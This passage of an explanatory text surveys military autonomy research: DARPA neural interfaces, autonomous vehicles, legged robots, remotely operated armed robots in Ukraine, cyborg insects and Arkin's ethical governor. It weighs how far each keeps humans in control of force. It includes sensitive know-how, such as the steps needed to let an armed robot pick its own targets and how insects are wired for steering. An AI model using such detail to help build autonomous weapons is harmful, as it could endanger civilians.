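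| Carnegie Mellon | Ultrasound guides light in and out | Electric fields that interfere with each other | No |
| Johns Hopkins | Light detects small changes in active tissue | None listed | No |
| PARC | None listed | Ultrasound combined with magnetic fields | No |
| Rice | Scattered light | Magnetic fields act on neurons made sensitive to them by a genetic method | Yes |
| Teledyne | Small magnetic sensors | Focused ultrasound | No |

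The teams first had to show that they could interact with neural tissue, and human trials were planned only for the last part of the four-year program. Battelle (2020) announced that it had received funding for the second of three phases. DARPA's program page now marks N3 as complete but gives no measured results, so it does not show whether any team met the targets or whether anyone tested a finished device on a person.

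Emondi expected drones, AI and cyber operations to make some conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology, and he hoped a direct link to the brain would keep commanders "meaningfully involved". DARPA's later AI pilots deal with the same problem by leaving the flying to software.

A faster link shortens the delay between a commander's thought and its effect, but it does not give the commander more time to think. On the Vincennes, a direct connection to the captain's brain would only have made the missile launch sooner.

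### Whether the operator has decided

If software reads a P300 and marks an object as a target before the viewer has thought about it, the viewer may not have decided anything. MIT Technology Review calls the signal "unconscious recognition". If that is right, a weapon connected to the signal would attack because of a reaction the operator never examined, even though the record would include a human response before every shot.

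The word "unconscious" probably goes too far, since participants in the *EEGFaceSem* experiment knew what they were looking for and deliberately noted each match. Some researchers even connect the signal with deciding. *Analyzing P300 Distractors for Target Reconstruction* (2018) cites a paper titled "The classic P300 encodes a build-to-threshold decision variable", which treats the wave as a trace of evidence adding up until the brain reaches a decision. But that decision would only be that the object on the screen is a vehicle. A viewer told to look for vehicles could produce the same signal for a rocket launcher and a tractor, and the signal includes no judgment about the family in the barn.

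If a brain response at 400 milliseconds is too early to count as a decision, a squeeze of the hand at 500 milliseconds is hardly more considered. But a person can recognize a target and choose not to squeeze. Someone watching for vehicles has much less control over whether a vehicle produces a P300, so a system that acts on the signal removes the chance to hold back.

Defenders of CT2WS can reply that it never acted on the signal in that way. According to Military Embedded Systems, the computer highlighted the images that had set off a brain response so that someone could review them further. The signal selected what a person looked at next, and any decision came after that closer review.

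That answer works well for a lookout with time to spare, but less well when thousands of images arrive and the reviewer opens only the highlighted ones, because an image that provoked no response may never get a second look. CT2WS missed 9 percent of its targets in tests without radar. In a search for signs of civilians near a target, a similar miss could leave the reviewer unaware of a reason to call off a strike.

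The reply also depends on the second look being independent of the first. A highlight on an image could discourage checking, as the F-14 label did on the Vincennes, especially if the reviewer knows that a colleague's brain "recognized" a threat. A device that writes to the brain, as N3 proposed, would make checking harder still, because the operator might not be able to tell its cue from a hunch of his own.

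## From 2004: robots that drive and walk for the army

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of American ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The Army fell far short. According to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*, its acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, called the target "pretty aggressive" before the deadline and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. The Army found ground robots useful for certain jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs, but each one needed a soldier to steer it by remote control.

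A driverless vehicle has to determine which ground it can cross. DARPA's land vehicle of the 1980s had managed this at walking pace. In 2004 the agency tried again, this time by offering a prize.

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

The first Grand Challenge offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across about 240 km of desert between Los Angeles and Las Vegas. Fifteen vehicles qualified, but none finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went the farthest, covering just under 12 km before it got stuck on a hairpin bend.

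DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race, over 212 km, in October 2005. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours, averaging about 31 km/h. All but one of the vehicles got farther than Sandstorm had the year before.

Shortly before the start of each race, DARPA gave the teams a list of GPS points marking the route, so the vehicles did not have to find their own way, but they had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles. According to *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), Stanley did this with GPS, a color camera, radar and lasers, along with a probabilistic method for judging terrain and a program that learned to drive on different surfaces.

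Stanley's lasers measured the height of the ground a short way ahead. When a vehicle pitches on a rough track, a small error in measuring its angle makes flat ground look like a step, so a simple program keeps braking for obstacles that do not exist. Stanley's software marked something as an obstacle only if the height difference was too large for measurement error to explain. The team tuned this calculation on recordings of a person driving, since any ground the person drove over was evidently drivable.

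The camera let Stanley see farther than its lasers could. When the lasers found a smooth patch nearby, the software learned what that patch looked like and searched for similar ground farther up the road. It kept relearning as the surface changed from gravel to dried mud. The earlier warning of hazards let Stanley drive faster.

### RACER

An enemy can jam GPS, and an army rarely has a list of safe points along a route through enemy territory. DARPA's Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency program (RACER), which began in 2021, aimed to produce software that needed neither and would work on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. *RoadRunner* (2024) describes X-Racer, the version from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

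A person gives the vehicle a set of positions to reach. The software tracks the vehicle's movement by comparing successive laser scans and combining them with readings from motion sensors. Four cameras film the surroundings, which a neural network labels as trail, ground, vegetation, rock or sky. The software builds a three-dimensional map from the laser and camera data as the vehicle moves, estimates which parts the vehicle can cross, and picks a path toward the next position.

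X-Racer drove a modified all-terrain vehicle off-road at up to 15 metres a second (54 km/h), close to the 60 km/h DARPA wanted in 1983. But *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) points out that the lasers return few measurements from distant ground, so the map becomes unreliable at long range and high speed. The software also needs half a second to turn sensor data into an estimate of drivable ground. At top speed, the vehicle travels 7.5 metres in that time, before it begins to brake.

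One remedy is to predict the ground the sensors have not measured. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) compares this to a driver who reaches the top of a hill and expects the road to continue, but slows down after seeing traffic cones. Stuart Young, the program's manager, says retraining the software for a new landscape now takes a day instead of weeks.

The public record of the tests is too limited to fully support the claims. DARPA reported higher speeds and fewer human interventions at a 2023 test in California. In Texas late that year, the vehicles drove with nobody aboard in a 15-square-mile area, according to DARPA (2024). In October 2025, Army engineers used a heavier RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. A month later, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance.

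In January 2026, DARPA said the technology was "ready for transition", in a statement that also invited private equity firms to invest. A sergeant who took part in the exercise said the system was working very well, but the statement includes no speed, distance or failure rate for the final tests. Young's figure of "12 or 15 km" refers to how far human scouts would otherwise have to go into enemy territory.

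None of this lets the vehicle make decisions about force. A person chooses the destination and the software chooses the route. On a reconnaissance mission, the route affects what the sensors record, and therefore which targets the staff later consider, but software that ranks the targets has far more influence.

### Machines that walk

DARPA also paid for robots with legs, because wheeled and tracked vehicles cannot follow infantry everywhere. Boston Dynamics built BigDog, a four-legged robot for carrying packs, in 2005. Unlike a standing table, whose weight stays between its legs, a trotting robot is always partly falling, and it stays upright by putting its next foot in the right place.

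Marc Raibert, the company's founder, had worked out a simple rule for this on one-legged hopping machines in the 1980s. The foot should land ahead of the hip by a distance

*x* = *vT*/2 + *k*(*v* − *u*)

where *v* is the robot's forward speed, *T* is how long the foot stays on the ground, *u* is the desired speed and *k* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose *T* is 0.4 seconds, *k* is 0.1 seconds, and the robot is trotting at the desired speed of 1 metre a second. Its foot lands 20 cm ahead. If a shove from behind raises its speed to 1.5 metres a second, the foot lands 35 cm ahead, and the longer step slows the body. BigDog combined this sort of foot placement with sensors in its joints and a device that measured tilt, which is how it recovered from kicks and from slipping on ice.

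Its larger successor, the Legged Squad Support System or LS3, was meant to carry about 180 kg for a Marine squad. Marines tried it in Hawaii in 2014 and shelved it the next year. Its gasoline engine was loud enough to give away their position, and they could not easily repair it on patrol. Boston Dynamics' quieter electric robot, Spot, could carry only about a tenth as much.

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015, robots had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs, as if in a damaged nuclear plant. DARPA interrupted the operators' radio link so that the robots would have to do some of the work unaided. A South Korean team won by completing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes, with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. Many of the two-legged robots fell over. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that Ukraine's army still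 considers humanoid robots too heavy, expensive and unstable for the front.

### Armed robots in Ukraine

The robots that Ukraine uses in large numbers mostly look like flatbed trolleys on tracks. They became necessary when small Russian drones made it too dangerous to drive trucks near the front. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. The vast majority were supply runs. The figures come from a scheme that gives units points for each successful mission. Units can spend the points on equipment, so they have a reason to record everything they do.

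A minority of the robots carry weapons. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the ground-robot company NC13, says that in the summer of 2025 his unit captured a position without infantry. Two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and drones controlled by a pilot miles away, and nobody fired. He calls it the first capture of its kind, which Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026) say in *‘Robots don’t bleed’* is hard to corroborate. Zinkevych also told them that the goal for 2026 was to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots, the same fraction Congress had once chosen for vehicles.

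Late in 2025 the same company used a robot with a heavy machine gun to hold off Russian troops for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, quotes Zinkevych as saying that only the robot was at the position, but LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that it served at several positions and left every two days for maintenance and ammunition. A soldier operated the robot remotely and fired the gun. The operator probably had help with aiming, since Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) describes turrets on such robots that scan a sector, follow anything warm or moving, and alert the operator.

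In an assault that Zinkevych described to Ukrainska Pravda, robots worked alongside infantry. One blew up a Russian position before the attack. A second, also carrying explosives, moved beside the soldiers until someone gave it coordinates and ordered it to attack. A third covered the advance with a grenade launcher. In all three cases people chose the target and ordered the attack. Artillery killed one Ukrainian soldier, and a fourth robot brought back his body.

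In 2026, a five-man Russian squad slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya and hid in some buildings. Operators killed them using three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns. Noone reports that the operators controlled all five machines but doesn't say how much the turrets' software helped them aim.

Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) relays claims from Russian channels that Ukraine sent 28 robots against positions near Lyman on 28 October 2026, and that Russian drones stopped them. This is the largest reported attack but also the least certain, and Ukraine had confirmed neither the number of robots nor the result by 6 November. On other missions that autumn, according to the Ukrainian corps involved, operators fired the robots' grenade launchers and then detonated the robots inside Russian fortifications.

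Another Ukrainian weapon, a turret with an automatic grenade launcher, is harder to classify. A soldier can give it the boundaries of a patch of forest in advance. If infantry are moving there, Zinkevych says, the turret "will independently engage targets across that zone in a zigzag pattern". His account leaves unclear whether a soldier or the turret detects the infantry and starts the firing. If a soldier does, the software only spreads the grenades. If the turret does, it is an autonomous weapon, and its target profile is anything that moves among those trees.

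### What the Droid TW would need to choose its own targets

The robot in the 45-day operation was a Droid TW, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. Its driving and its gun turret are both partly automated.

LBC reports that AI lets the Droid cross rough terrain automatically. The AI probably helps it get past obstacles more than it plans long routes, because Noone finds that even robots with the latest machine vision struggle in the churned-up ground between the armies. Better driving software would not bring the Droid closer to choosing targets, because software like X-Racer calculates where a vehicle can go and treats a person only as an obstacle.

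The turret has its own cameras and software. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW* advertises AI for "enemy personnel recognition", with optional equipment for "autonomous target acquisition". In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*, the company's chief executive describes more modest functions, with one mode that alerts the operator when anything in the scene moves and another that detects people. The thermal camera finds a person at 600 to 700 metres, while the gun can hit one at a kilometre. Detecting a person is also not the same as recognizing an enemy, and such a detector would have registered the two Russians who surrendered in 2025 only as moving people.

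To combine the driving and the shooting, engineers would have to add software that distinguishes enemy fighters from Ukrainian soldiers, civilians, the wounded and people surrendering. They would need rules for which target to attack, where and for how long the robot may search, and when it must stop. The route planner would have to find firm ground with a clear line of fire and nobody behind the target. Finally, the software would have to pull the trigger, which is by far the easiest step because motors already aim the gun and the trigger is already electric. A unit in a hurry could therefore skip the difficult steps and build a robot that shoots at whatever its detector marks as a person.

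Ukrainian officers say they do not want that. One who goes by Afghan told the BBC, in a report that MyJoyOnline reprinted, that the operator must make the final decision because a robot may pick the wrong person or attack a civilian. He said many of the limits on autonomy are self-imposed for ethical and legal reasons. Ukrainska Pravda gives the more practical reason that the machine might shoot Ukrainian troops. Either way, the limit is a choice that the army could reverse without new technology.

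The main pressure to reverse it comes from the radio link. Operators rely heavily on Starlink satellite terminals, and Noone reports that Russia is working with China on ways to block them. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects Ukraine to work hard on full autonomy in response, as both sides increasingly have with aerial drones. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote control saves the operator's life without greatly reducing the number of people needed. But automatic alerts already let one operator watch three or four sectors from a shelter, which weakens the labor argument for full autonomy.

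Autonomous driving could solve most of the problem with the link without giving the robot control of its gun. Most missions are supply runs, and a supply robot that loses its signal needs only to drive on to the trench or back to base, which is the kind of task RACER worked on. An armed robot could hold its fire and drive home. The army would then lose the use of the gun whenever the signal failed, which a commander with no infantry in the trench might find unacceptable.

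## From 2006: cyborg insects

In March 2006, five months after the second desert race, DARPA asked researchers to turn living insects into remote-controlled scouts. A cyborg insect is a living insect that people steer with electrical signals from electronics attached to or implanted in it. DARPA called the program Hybrid Insect Micro-Electro-Mechanical Systems (HI-MEMS), after the tiny machines made much like computer chips.

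According to Computerwoche's *DOD seeks army of cyborg bugs*, DARPA wanted an insect with a range of 100 yards (about 91 metres) that an operator could guide, by remote control and perhaps GPS, to within five metres of a target, meaning a place to observe. The insect would carry a gas sensor, a microphone and a video camera, which DARPA hoped to power from the insect's body heat and movement. FlightGlobal reported that the agency wanted a cheap way to find weapons and explosives inside buildings or caves.

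Five metres is a demanding standard because an insect flying straight for 91 metres would miss if its heading were off by more than about three degrees. An operator could correct its course, but would need to know where the insect was, and GPS works badly inside buildings and not at all in caves.

### Why DARPA wanted living insects

The program's manager, Amit Lal, was an engineer on leave from Cornell University. Live Science's *Implants Create Insect Cyborgs* reports that he credited the idea to *Sparrowhawk*, a 1990 novel by Thomas Easton in which hackers take over giant animals that have implanted controls.

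The practical argument for using live insects was about energy. *Cyborg Beetles* (Maharbiz and Sato, 2010) describes the best artificial fliers of the time. A Dutch one weighed three grams and carried a camera, and a Harvard one weighed only 0.06 grams, but nobody could steer it after takeoff. Such machines could not carry enough battery to fly for more than a few minutes.

An insect stores much of its energy as fat, which releases about 37,000 joules per gram. The battery in Cornell's early moth experiments held roughly 700 joules per gram, assuming it ran at 3 volts, which is typical of small lithium cells. Muscle loses most of its fuel's energy as heat, but even if only a tenth of the fat's energy became useful work, a gram of fat would still do about five times as much work as a gram of battery driving a perfectly efficient motor. The insect can also refuel by eating.

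Insects also have efficient wings. A fly's main flight muscles squeeze its thorax, the middle part of the body, and the thorax makes the wings vibrate like a tuning fork, about 200 times a second. An insect keeps its own balance and adjusts to gusts, so the electronics only have to steer it.

### Moths that grew up with implants

The Cornell team used the tobacco hawkmoth, which has a wingspan of about 10 cm and can carry up to a gram. Attaching electronics to an adult moth is difficult because its body is hard and covered in loose scales, and the equipment tends to shift and damage tissue. Bozkurt, Gilmour and colleagues (*Insect–Machine Interface Based Neurocybernetics*, 2009) therefore operated on the pupa, the stage between caterpillar and moth, when the body is rebuilding itself.

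The researchers chilled each pupa to anaesthetize it, cut four small slits in its thorax, and pushed in a flexible probe with gold contacts at the tips. This took less than a minute. The slits healed by themselves, and muscle grew through holes in the probe, anchoring it. The best time to operate was seven days before the moth emerged. Any earlier, the tissue that would become muscle was so liquid that it leaked out, and any later, the muscle had already formed and did not hold the probe well.

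Ninety percent of the moths emerged, with fully inflated wings. The probes reached the right muscles in 98 percent of more than 100 insertions. The team tested 80 contacts on probes inserted late in the pupal stage. About 10 percent of them could not drive the muscles, and the team did not know why.

The team then sent 5-volt pulses to the muscles that move the wings up and down. Pulses on one side made a flying moth turn toward that side, and rapid pulses to both sets of muscles at once stopped its wings. But the moths were hanging from the cable that supplied the pulses, so the experiment did not show that a free moth could turn and stay in the air. Bozkurt and colleagues give no success rate for the turns. Lal, whose program paid for the work, also co-wrote the paper, which is a reason to want an independent test.

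The evidence is therefore much stronger for the surgery than for the steering. The surgery is also hard for an army to exploit, because adult hawkmoths live for only two or three weeks and it would need a constant supply of new moths.

### Steering adult beetles

Michel Maharbiz, an engineer at Berkeley, got involved after attending a DARPA workshop that Lal organized. He chose beetles because they can carry more than moths and are easier to operate on than flies. He and Hirotaka Sato, a chemist, spent their first six months on a species sold in pet shops as food for geckos. They threw the beetles into the air hundreds of times, but the beetles would not open their wings.

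They had more success with Texas green June beetles, pests that fruit farmers sold them for five dollars each. They glued fine wires near the wing muscles and at the base of the head. Rapid pulses between the parts of the brain that process vision made a beetle start flying 97 percent of the time, even if it was walking along a table. One longer pulse stopped its wings, and it fell and crawled on. The researchers could weaken the wingbeat without stopping it by switching quickly between the two signals.

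To turn the insect left, researchers stimulated a muscle on its right side, which made the right wing push harder. In moths, a pulse instead produced a turn toward the stimulated side, so a controller designed for one species could steer another the wrong way.

By 2010 the team could start and stop a free-flying giant flower beetle by radio, turn it left or right, and make it fly in rough circles. The 97 percent figure applies only to starting flight, and Maharbiz and Sato do not say how many beetles it covers. They give no comparable figure for turns, which matter more for reaching a target.

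They were also developing software with Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley researcher who worked on autonomous helicopters. An operator would request a 20-degree change of heading, and the software would calculate which muscle to stimulate and for how long. The beetle would still keep its own balance and adjust for wind. As with DARPA's RACER vehicles, the operator would choose the direction without controlling each movement.

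### The weight and power budget

Every sensor on an insect has to share the load with the controls and battery.

| Insect | What it can carry | What the researchers fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco hawkmoth | Up to 1 g | A circuit board and battery, in Cornell's 2008 design |
| Texas green June beetle | 0.2 to 0.45 g | A controller with commands loaded in advance, because a radio was too heavy |
| Giant flower beetle | 1.6 to 2.4 g, if it carries 20 to 30 percent of its 8 g body weight | A controller, radio and battery, and later tiny microphones |

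Live Science puts Cornell's moth electronics at about 500 mg and the battery at 240 mg, but does not make clear whether the first figure includes the second. The moth can carry another 500 mg of sensors if the battery is included, but only 260 mg if it is not. In the latter case, adding a second battery would leave 20 mg for the camera, microphone and gas sensor together.

The battery's capacity was 16 milliamp-hours. At 3 volts, the energy it stores is

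16 mAh × 3 V = 48 milliwatt-hours

If the controller and radio drew 15 milliwatts on average, a 48-milliwatt-hour battery could run them for 3.2 hours. If a camera and video link raised the total to 150 milliwatts, the battery would last 19 minutes, and probably less, because small batteries deliver less of their energy when they drain fast.

These power draws are only illustrative, but they show that watching the building would drain the battery far more than getting there. At two metres a second, a moth would cover 91 metres in under a minute, and almost any battery could last that long. Surveillance would soon exhaust a small one. This is why DARPA wanted to draw power from the insect, which might be able to fly for hours after a battery had become too weak to transmit.

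### What the program achieved

HI-MEMS met its goal of growing an insect around working electronics. Its researchers also controlled a beetle by radio in free flight, at least for simple maneuvers. Neither the moth team nor the beetle team reported flying an insect 100 yards to a chosen point. In December 2010, Maharbiz and Sato still described guiding a beetle around obstacles as future work. The moths' electronics were powered by a cable and the beetles' by a battery. The beetles' microphones picked up their own wingbeats so that the controller could time its pulses, and were not used to record conversations.

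It is unclear when or how DARPA ended the program. Nextgov (2012) described it as active in March of that year. Army Recognition's *NATO Deploys German Programmable Cyborg Insect Swarms for Urban and Tunnel Reconnaissance* describes nearly two decades of American work under HI-MEMS but gives no end date or final result. On the published evidence, DARPA demonstrated good control of insects but was far from producing one that could serve as a scout.

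### Cockroaches with backpacks

Later work moved mostly to insects that crawl. A crawling insect doesn't have to lift its load into the air, and it can stop and watch. But it is much slower than a flying one, so someone has to bring it close to the building.

Sato went on to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where his group automated the assembly of cyborg cockroaches. Army Recognition reports that machines can now attach a backpack in about a minute and that researchers have steered groups of cockroaches through terrain full of obstacles. Japanese teams have added thin solar panels to make the insects less dependent on batteries.

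Researchers can steer a cockroach by putting electrodes on its antennae. A cockroach uses its antennae to feel its way, so a pulse to one can make it turn as if it had touched a wall. Researchers can also stimulate the clusters of nerve cells in the thorax that help control its legs. With either method the insect may habituate, responding less as the signal repeats. Genbeta's *Crean cucarachas cyborg guiadas por IA* describes an experiment by Rui Li and colleagues that kept a cockroach under control for three hours. Their software adjusted the pulses as the response weakened and added other pulses to restore it. Three hours would be enough to search a house, but a laboratory result doesn't show that control would last that long in rubble with a heavier backpack.

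The German start-up SWARM Biotactics wants to sell such insects to armies. Founded in 2024, it had raised €13 million by the summer of 2025, according to Resilience Media's *Germany’s SWARM Biotactics Raises €10M to Deploy Insect-Based Bio-Robots*. The company uses Madagascar hissing cockroaches, which are large and hardy, and fits them with cameras, microphones or small radars. Insects in a group can carry different equipment, so that one films while others relay the signal or help locate the group.

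Jacobs, in *A German startup is turning cockroaches into cyborg spies*, reports that the system weighs up to 15 grams and that the goal is 10 grams, to reduce the strain on the animal. *German Army to equip reconnaissance cockroaches with AI* (2026) instead puts the backpack alone at about 20 grams. Both weights are several times what a giant flower beetle can lift.

In *SWARM Biotactics GmbH*, its entry for the Enforce Tac security trade fair, the company claims that it can "fully control" its insects. The research on habituation makes this hard to accept without test results. The company's chief executive, Stefan Wilhelm, also says that production will scale "through breeding, not factories". That is true of the cockroaches, but each one needs a factory-made backpack with a radio, a battery and sensors.

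### Whether NATO forces have deployed them

In February 2026 Wilhelm announced that the company had "deployed" its swarms with paying NATO customers, including the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. DefenseMirror's *That Cockroach in Your Kitchen Could Be a Spy* (2026) and Army Recognition repeated the claim. The Indian Express's *AI warfare* quoted the announcement but said that NATO forces were reportedly field-testing the insects.

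The Bundeswehr's own statements support the more cautious version. Sven Weizenegger, head of the Cyber Innovation Hub, where the Bundeswehr tries out new technology, had earlier confirmed to Reuters that the company had made a proposal (Harici, *German army considers proposal for cybernetic cockroach swarms*). On 21 April 2026, almost two months after the announcement, the hub published videos of what it described as a test, in which cockroaches scouted a building at the army's reconnaissance school in Munster. The defence journalist Wiegold (2026), in *Kämpfen mit Kakerlaken*, called it part of the first practical trials in the Bundeswehr.

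Wilhelm himself told CBS that he expected the first larger deployments within 18 to 24 months, according to Jacobs. The simplest reading is that "deployed" meant supplied to a customer for trials. The Munster test shows that the Bundeswehr is seriously interested, but not that soldiers have used the insects on an operation. Army Recognition names no NATO customer other than the Bundeswehr.

The hub did not publish figures that would show whether the insects are useful, such as how many reached the right room, how long they stayed under control, or how often the radio failed. Army Recognition points out that their tiny antennas and weak signals make them easy to jam. An enemy can also use insecticide.

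### Why they carry sensors and not weapons

People began to fear that someone would arm the insects soon after the program started. Common Dreams (2008) cited a scientist close to HI-MEMS who thought the insects might one day carry "bio weapons", though DARPA had asked for sensors.

SWARM Biotactics has given people more reason for this fear. Wiegold reports that a company promotional video showed cockroaches carrying explosives, although the Bundeswehr did not appear to have tested this. *German Army to equip reconnaissance cockroaches with AI* treats explosives as part of the company's plans and notes that the army's video left them out. In Jacobs's account, the company's work with the Bundeswehr focused on reconnaissance, not offensive use.

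The small payload explains much of this. A standard American hand grenade contains about 180 grams of explosive. Even if explosive replaced a cockroach's entire 20-gram backpack, the insect would carry only about a ninth as much, with no radio or battery left to steer it. A charge that small could still injure someone nearby, but a cheap drone can deliver a whole grenade in seconds. A cockroach can enter a room unnoticed, which makes it more useful for carrying a camera than a small charge.

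An insect's small carrying capacity does not rule out its use as a biological weapon, because germs and toxins weigh almost nothing. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Giant cockroaches could soon crawl through collapsed buildings for rescue* described cockroaches with cameras and injectors that reached their targets 95 percent of the time. Their designers want to help people trapped under rubble, but the device shows that a small payload can affect a person's body. The main barrier to hostile use is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons and any equipment designed to deliver them. Germany and the United States have joined it.

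An armed swarm would also be an unusual kind of autonomous weapon. SWARM Biotactics is working on software that would let one operator send dozens of insects toward a place without steering each one. If the insects carried explosives, nobody would choose the exact spot where each charge went off, because it would depend partly on the software and partly on the cockroaches' preference for dark corners.

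### How an insect's data could lead to a strike

An unarmed cockroach can still contribute to a killing. Maharbiz and Sato suggested using insects to count and identify the people inside a building before a commander decides whether to send in soldiers. The same information could help a commander decide whether to bomb the building.

Suppose a cockroach enters the barn from the earlier example, next to the suspected rocket launcher. Its camera or radar picks up movement, and the other insects help fix its position. Software labels the movement as two people and adds them to a map with the drone's footage of the truck. The officer who approves the strike may see only two dots beside a launcher. The Bundeswehr's hub says it could add automated analysis and AI pattern recognition later, and Army Recognition expects software to merge the reports of several insects into one picture.

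The cockroach's camera could save a sleeping family by showing attackers that they are inside, which an aerial drone could not see through the roof. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to check for civilians. As such sensors become cheap and reliable, commanders will find it harder to argue that looking inside was not feasible.

Someone could mistake an incomplete search for a complete one. A cockroach that spends ten minutes under a cupboard may detect no movement while children sleep in the next room. The software could then estimate that there are no civilians in the building, and the officer would have no way of knowing how little of it the insect had covered. An error of a few metres in the insect's position could also make two armed men appear to be in the wrong house. To use the data safely, the officer would need to see which rooms the insects had entered, how certain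 their positions were, and what they had detected.

### Objections to using animals as equipment

Wilhelm says the procedure is painless and the cockroaches need a good life to perform well. The claim that it is painless goes beyond the evidence. Genbeta cites a review by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues that found strong evidence consistent with pain in adult cockroaches, along with gaps in the research. This does not prove that cockroaches suffer, but it makes it hard to assume they don't, especially when the method involves putting electrodes into them.

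Maharbiz and Sato offer better evidence for their beetles, which flew, ate and mated normally and lived as long as beetles without implants. This suggests the implants did no serious lasting harm. It is weaker evidence of what the beetles felt during the operation or when a pulse started their wings, since an animal can feed and breed despite pain.

Even if the insects felt nothing, critics could reasonably raise a second objection, that this research goes further than putting animals to work because it redesigns them as parts. Armies have long used horses and dogs, but a trained horse can still refuse its rider. Maharbiz and Sato wanted to be able to override a beetle that tried to do something else, because an insect that could ignore commands would make "a crummy robot". In one HI-MEMS experiment that FlightGlobal describes, researchers shortened a moth's body to save weight and put a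 component where segments of its abdomen would have been.

Defenders can argue that sending a cockroach through a doorway may spare a soldier from going in, and that people kill insects in enormous numbers for much weaker reasons. The farmers who sold Maharbiz his June beetles were glad to be rid of them. The argument is strong if insects feel little or nothing. If they do feel pain, the number farmers kill is a reason to worry about farming too, and does not make the military use harmless.

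Maharbiz and Sato also argued that working on insects lets researchers avoid mistakes in later work on rats, mice and ultimately people, and postpone harder questions about free will. But working on insects postpones those questions only if insects have no experiences that matter, and the evidence on insect pain puts that in doubt.

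## From 2007: whether a weapon can obey the laws of war, and who answers when it fails

An armed robot or insect swarm that chose its own targets would need some way to keep its attacks within the law. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed building software to do this. Communications of the ACM reports that he received a three-year, $300,000 Army grant. He first surveyed military people, roboticists and policymakers about lethal robots, then designed a system and built a prototype. Arkin (2008) says in *Governing lethal behavior* that the aim is to ensure that robots do not behave illegally or unethically on the battlefield. Philosophers were already asking who would be to blame if robots behaved that way.

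### The ethical governor

Arkin called his program an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine running safely. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and it works in steps:

1. Confirm that a person has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. Check how certain the robot is about what the target is. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not fire, but it can try to get a better look.
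3. Turn the situation into simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital".
4. Compare the statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
5. Look for an order that requires the attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is none, block the attack.
6. Search for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm below a limit, which rises with the military value of the target.
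7. Allow the attack, or block it and report which rule was the reason.

Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and its control software ordered an attack. The governor blocked the attack because the funeral was in a cemetery, which counted as protected cultural property. That rule would not have covered the same funeral in an open field.

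In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The attack broke no prohibition, and a standing order required it, so the governor went on to weigh the civilian harm against this table:

| Military value of the target | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The convoy had a value of 2. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack. If someone had given the convoy a value of 1, the governor would have had to reject that bomb drop.

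The search also started with the most powerful weapon and stopped at the first acceptable result, so it never compared the bomb with the drone's Hellfire missiles. In the team's made-up figures, the bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy. A Hellfire endangered civilians within only 20 feet, but its chance of destroying the convoy was 20 percent. A commander who compared the two might still have chosen the bomb.

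The values in the table were also hypothetical, but any working version would need real ones. Whoever chose them would be deciding how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, which the law leaves open, and would be making much of the proportionality judgment months before anyone knew about the taxi.

### Arkin's case for robots without fear

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can quickly combine information from many sensors. It also need not suffer from the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of the USS Vincennes.

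His evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 US Army Surgeon General's report on troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

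These figures are good evidence that soldiers need help, but they don't measure how well a robot would do. Arkin had no comparable error rate for machines, and he listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". DARPA did not try to measure whether autonomous systems are ready for ethically difficult situations until the 2020s.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 both support and weaken his argument. The computer felt no fear, but its overly broad target profile did the same harm that a frightened person's expectations would have. However, a battery with no crew to protect could have waited for the British Tornado's path to change, if the army was willing to lose the radar.

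Arkin also cites interviews with American soldiers from the Second World War, in which only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had the chance to. Historians have questioned that research. If it is even roughly right, reluctance to kill has saved many lives, and a robot would lack that reluctance unless someone programmed it in.

### Objections that better machines could weaken

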